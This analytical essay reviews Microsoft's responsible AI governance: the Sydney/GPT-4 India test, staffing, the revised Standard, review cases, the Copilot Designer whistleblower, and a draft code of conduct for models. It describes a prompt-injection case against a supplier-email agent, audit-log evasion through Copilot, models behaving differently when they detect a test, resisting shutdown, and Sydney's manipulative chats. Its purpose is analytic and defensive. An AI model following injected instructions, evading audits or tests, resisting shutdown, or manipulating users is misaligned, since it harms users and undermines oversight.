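According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), Microsoft confirmed after the New Yorker article that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam doesn't quote the confirmation or name a spokesperson. If the report is accurate, Shaw was wrong about the model, but we still wouldn't know whether Microsoft had the board's approval.

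It is easy to confuse three different releases:

| Release | Model | Joint safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Older Sydney chatbot, in India from late 2020 | "Earlier models", according to Microsoft | The trial began before the companies set up the board's processes |
| Bing test in India, 2022 | GPT-4, according to Hagey and the New Yorker; Shaw denied it in 2024 | Not approved, according to the same reports |
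| Bing Chat preview, February 2023 | An early version of GPT-4 | Approved by a predecessor to the board, according to Shaw |

Microsoft's 2023 statement and the New Yorker's report can both be true, because the joint review could have taken place after the Indian test and before the February launch. But if the Indian test did use GPT-4, Microsoft's statement leaves out the important fact that members of the public in India had already used the model before that review, even though the companies were supposed to review a model before its first release.

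Shaw's mention of a predecessor is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that the board's processes dated from 2021. The companies may have reorganized or renamed the body. Some joint committee seems to have been operating by winter 2022. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman told OpenAI's directors that winter that the committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but one director later learned that it had approved only one.

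None of these accounts proves that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* says the GPT-4 test in India was Sydney, and the dates fit, since Microsoft had received OpenAI's model that summer. Kokotajlo's claim that the board heard about strange behavior fits too. But Microsoft may still have been running the older chatbot, also called Sydney, in India at the time.

Kokotajlo and Shaw disagree more about the Indian test than about the February launch. Shaw said the reviewers approved the launch, and Kokotajlo said they did nothing to stop it. The important question is how much the reviewers knew. If Kokotajlo is right, they let the launch go ahead after hearing that Bing had been acting strangely toward users. Otherwise, they may never have seen the complaints that had been on Microsoft's forum since November.

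## Did Microsoft follow through on leadership, governance and staffing?

In her May 2023 post, Crampton promised that Microsoft would hire more responsible AI staff, move existing employees onto the work full time, and share its progress. That July, the company committed to publishing an annual report on the program, and it has since published reports in 2024, 2025 and 2026. These reports, all written by Microsoft itself, are the fullest account of what happened next.

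### People: a count that stops at the end of 2023

The first of the three, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), gives the headcount most comparable to Crampton's. The company's "responsible AI community" grew from 350 people to over 400 in the second half of 2023, which Microsoft called a 16.6% increase (to about 408 people). More than half worked on responsible AI full time, and the additions included both existing employees and new hires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024).

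If Microsoft counted the same way as Crampton had in May, its full-time responsible AI staff grew from 129 to more than 200 by the end of the year. The number of part-timers must then have fallen from about 220 to about 200 or fewer. The simplest explanation is that Microsoft moved some of them onto responsible AI full time, as Crampton had promised.

The advocacy group Center for AI Policy was unimpressed. Its *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) treats the 400 people as roughly 300 full-time jobs and compares them with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023, which would mean that at most 4% of the company's AI workforce was working on responsible AI. The 300 is a guess, and a company that expects ordinary engineers to do much of this work needs fewer specialists. Still, the comparison shows that 400 is a small number at Microsoft.

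Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the community's roles, from accountable vice presidents down to champions, but doesn't say how many people fill them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) doesn't give a headcount either. It reports instead that 99% of employees had completed the latest business conduct course, which covers responsible AI, and that more than 4,000 people had attended 45 optional sessions since January 2026. These training figures can't be compared with the earlier headcounts of 350 and 129.

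Meanwhile, the workload grew. Product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert guidance in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026, about ten per working day. Microsoft's AI Red Team ran 67 testing operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025.

Microsoft has tried to make the reviews more efficient. Employees now answer a few factual questions about a product, and software sends them the requirements that apply to it. The company says it added quality checks at the same time. Without a staff count, it is impossible to tell whether each case gets as much expert attention as it did in 2023.

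### Governance: new rules for AI agents

In 2023, Microsoft drew up requirements for generative AI based on its 2022 Responsible AI Standard. In February 2025, it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which covers advanced models that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety. It then rebuilt the Standard with help from more than 80 employees on over 30 teams, and described the result in the 2026 report.

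The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, and the Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses or offers to the public. The Developer Chapter sets core requirements for every model, platform or application, and adds "scenario" requirements for riskier cases, such as frontier models and AI agents. An agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email or a web browser, without a person directing each step.

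Suppose a team is building an agent that reads messages from suppliers and can send replies. The team first has to define what it is building and which scenarios apply, then look for ways the agent could fail. A supplier's email might contain a hidden instruction to forward a confidential contract, an attack called prompt injection. An attacker might also plant false information in the agent's memory, or get it to use permissions it should not have. Microsoft has added methods for finding such threats to the Standard and trained more than 3,000 engineers to use them. Its related security rules cover the agent's identity, data access and memory, a log of its actions, and a reliable way to shut it down.

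For example, Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings in Microsoft's office software, qualified for a Sensitive Uses review. The reviewers and the AI Red Team identified prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy among the main risks. The product team tested for them and added safeguards. Cowork can access only data that its user can access, and it asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions.

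That exception could matter because a user who tells Cowork to answer every supplier has arguably approved all the replies in advance, including any influenced by a hidden instruction. Cowork also flags suspected attacks, but Microsoft reports only that tests showed "a higher degree of resistance", without a number or a point of comparison.

Microsoft also added a Sensitive Interactions Policy, which covers open-ended conversation, memory and personalization. It requires teams to prevent their systems from acting too much like people and to help users avoid "emotional entanglement", with stronger protection for young people. The policy came about three years after Bing Chat, and it would have applied directly to the behavior that made Sydney famous, such as telling a columnist to leave his wife.

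The 2022 Standard let teams set most of the thresholds their systems had to meet. The 2026 report describes how the new Standard is organized but doesn't reproduce its requirements, so it doesn't show whether this has changed. Microsoft does ban all deployments in its "restricted" categories, and it added categories to match practices that the European Union's AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring.

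Measurement is also difficult. Microsoft's own researchers found serious weaknesses in common red-teaming metrics and in tests that use one AI system to grade another, and a strict pass mark is of little use if the test doesn't measure the right thing.

### What reviews changed

In 2024, 77% of the cases that staff reported to the Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team for extra scrutiny involved generative AI. The figure shows how far the team's work had moved from older systems such as face recognition, but it doesn't measure what share of Microsoft's AI was generative or how often reviewers found problems.

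In the year to June 2026 the team handled more than 450 cases, or about 38 a month, compared with about 14 a month in the months before Crampton's post. Over 30% of the 450 involved agents or similar systems. The team has processed more than 1,900 cases since 2019.

Case counts show that staff use the process, but the more important question is what happens to the products. Both recent reports describe cases in which testing or review led to changes:

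| Product | Concern | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Voice, 2024 | The system might imitate a real person's voice | Blocked speech that differed too much from the voices on offer |
| Smart Impression, which drafts summaries for radiologists | A summary might not match the radiologist's findings | Left the feature off by default and required a radiologist to approve each draft |
| Phi-4 Multimodal, a small AI model | It guessed sensitive traits from people's voices in 27% of test prompts | Added an instruction not to, which cut the rate to 0.4% |
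| MAI-Image-1, an image generator | It might add children to a scene when nobody had asked for them | Made the filter stricter, although it then blocked some harmless images |

These are real changes, and the Phi-4 result is especially informative because it includes before-and-after figures. The MAI-Image-1 team also accepted a worse product to make it safer. But none of the four products was stopped, and the 2026 report doesn't describe any release that a review stopped or delayed. Several products went first to a limited group of users, which can reduce harm, but Microsoft presents this as its normal release process.

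Companies have understandable reasons to keep quiet about abandoned products, but Microsoft has disclosed a decision like this before, when it described turning down a California police department. With more than 450 sensitive cases in a year, it could at least publish how many it approved, approved with conditions, or refused.

The 2026 report discloses more about problems after release. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to reach files without leaving a trace in the audit logs customers rely on. Microsoft searched more than 90 million records from another logging system, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault. Its security center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases.

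### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

In March 2024, CNBC reported on a complaint from Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, about Copilot Designer, an image generator built on OpenAI's technology. Jones began testing the tool in his spare time in December 2023. He found that it produced sexualized images of women in violent scenes and pictures of teenagers with assault rifles, and that a prompt about abortion rights could produce images of demons and monsters.

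Jones reported his findings internally that month. According to CNBC, Microsoft acknowledged his concerns and referred him to OpenAI, but would not withdraw the product. When OpenAI did not reply, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft's lawyers told him to take down. In March he wrote to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. He wanted the company to remove the tool until it had better safeguards, and he asked the board for an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents.

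Microsoft answered that it had strong internal channels for investigating such problems and encouraged employees to use them, which Jones had already done. Days after his letters became public, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts he had complained about, including "pro choice". Other prompts still produced disturbing pictures, such as bloody scenes for "car accident".

Jones did not work on the product, and he may not have known about fixes already under way. Even so, the timing looks bad for Microsoft, because the visible changes came about three months after his first report and within days of the press coverage. Blocking a few phrases also did little to stop the model from adding violence that nobody had requested. With Bing Chat, Microsoft could say that a complaint on a public forum had not reached the right people, but that argument is harder to make about Jones,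 an employee who raised the matter repeatedly.

His case also seems to conflict with a statement in the 2025 report. Microsoft wrote that none of its "incident-level events" in 2024 resulted from a malfunction or benign use, and that all of them involved people trying to misuse its products. But the prompt "pro choice" is an ordinary phrase. Microsoft may have judged the images not serious enough to count as an incident, or dated the problem to 2023. Either way, a reader of that report would not learn that harmless prompts had produced such images.

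Microsoft has since updated its whistleblower policy and process to cover concerns about AI, according to the 2026 report. This addresses the right weakness, but the company doesn't mention Jones or explain what an employee in his position could now do differently.

### Leadership: the same two chairs

Brad Smith and Kevin Scott still lead the Responsible AI Council, and Crampton is still Chief Responsible AI Officer. That continuity is some evidence that Microsoft followed through, since a company that had lost interest might have let the council lapse. The later reports also say that the council meets every quarter, which Crampton did not mention in 2023.

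Its members are corporate vice presidents from across the business. Each is accountable for whether their group follows the rules, and managers below them apply the policies day to day. The board committee that oversaw the program in 2023 still does.

This arrangement makes it easier to know whom to blame when a division ignores the rules. It doesn't resolve Scott's conflict of interest as co-chair, and the vice presidents also want their own products to succeed. The 2026 report gives no example of a decision the council made.

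In 2023 Crampton reported directly to Smith. Her Office of Responsible AI's current place in the company is less clear. Smith signed the foreword to the 2024 report with her, but in 2025 her co-author was Teresa Hutson, corporate vice president of the Trusted Technology Group. Hutson and Crampton also presented that report together in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025). Crampton signed the 2026 foreword alone. The shared 2025 foreword suggests that Hutson's group and Crampton's office work closely together, but it doesn't establish who reports to whom.

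### A code of conduct for the models themselves

On 14 September 2026 another Microsoft division, Microsoft AI, which builds the company's own MAI models, released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for public comment. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the division, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

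Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct for AI models is meant to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Daws (2026) noted in *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct* that the consultation covers limits on both training and deployment.

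The Standard sets requirements for Microsoft's staff when they build or deploy a system, while the Code describes how a model should behave. For the supplier agent, the Standard calls for a reliable way to shut it down, and the Code would require the underlying model not to try to prevent the shutdown. The two could therefore reinforce each other, since the Code would describe the behavior that a team has to test for under the Standard.

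The Code is also narrower because it applies to Microsoft's in-house models. Microsoft builds many of its products on other companies' models, especially OpenAI's. For those products, it would have to rely on the developers' training or on its own safeguards around the models.

Writing a rule down does not ensure that a model will follow it. In research described in the 2026 report, Microsoft found that reasoning models behave differently when they detect a test, and that they were more likely to comply with harmful requests that seemed hypothetical or free of consequences. A model might therefore accept shutdown in a test and resist it in use, or the reverse. Microsoft would need evidence from realistic conditions to show that training on the Code had worked.

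Suleyman wants outsiders to see some of that evidence. He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that coordination between the leading AI companies would mean telling third parties how capable their models are. The Code is a statement of intent until Microsoft adopts a final version and trains models on it.

### What outsiders have assessed

There is little independent evidence about Microsoft's program. The closest thing to a recent score comes from *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025), which assessed twelve companies' frameworks, including Microsoft's, against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, so Microsoft's was at most 35%. Companies generally failed to set numerical limits on acceptable risk or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

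That is a poor result, though the researchers graded companies' documents, not their practices. Microsoft revised its framework in early 2026, after the study, adding detail on loss of control and on the company's testing. But Microsoft wrote that the changes did not reflect shifts in operational policy.

Two better-known scorecards contain little current information about Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute did not grade the company in either 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index counts how many of 100 kinds of information a developer discloses. It gave Microsoft 62 out of 100 in May 2024 for its Phi-2 model, but did not include the company in its 2025 edition.

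Microsoft also points to certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Outside auditors had certified Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat by early 2025, and the 2026 report lists nine certified products. Certification gives some assurance that the management processes described in the reports exist, but it has no score and doesn't measure how often a product causes harm. Microsoft was also a key contributor to the standard.

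The company has gone further by inviting outsiders to test its systems. Over the past year it worked with ten firms on general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. Such tests are better evidence than a certificate of whether the safeguards work, but the 2026 report doesn't include the testers' findings.
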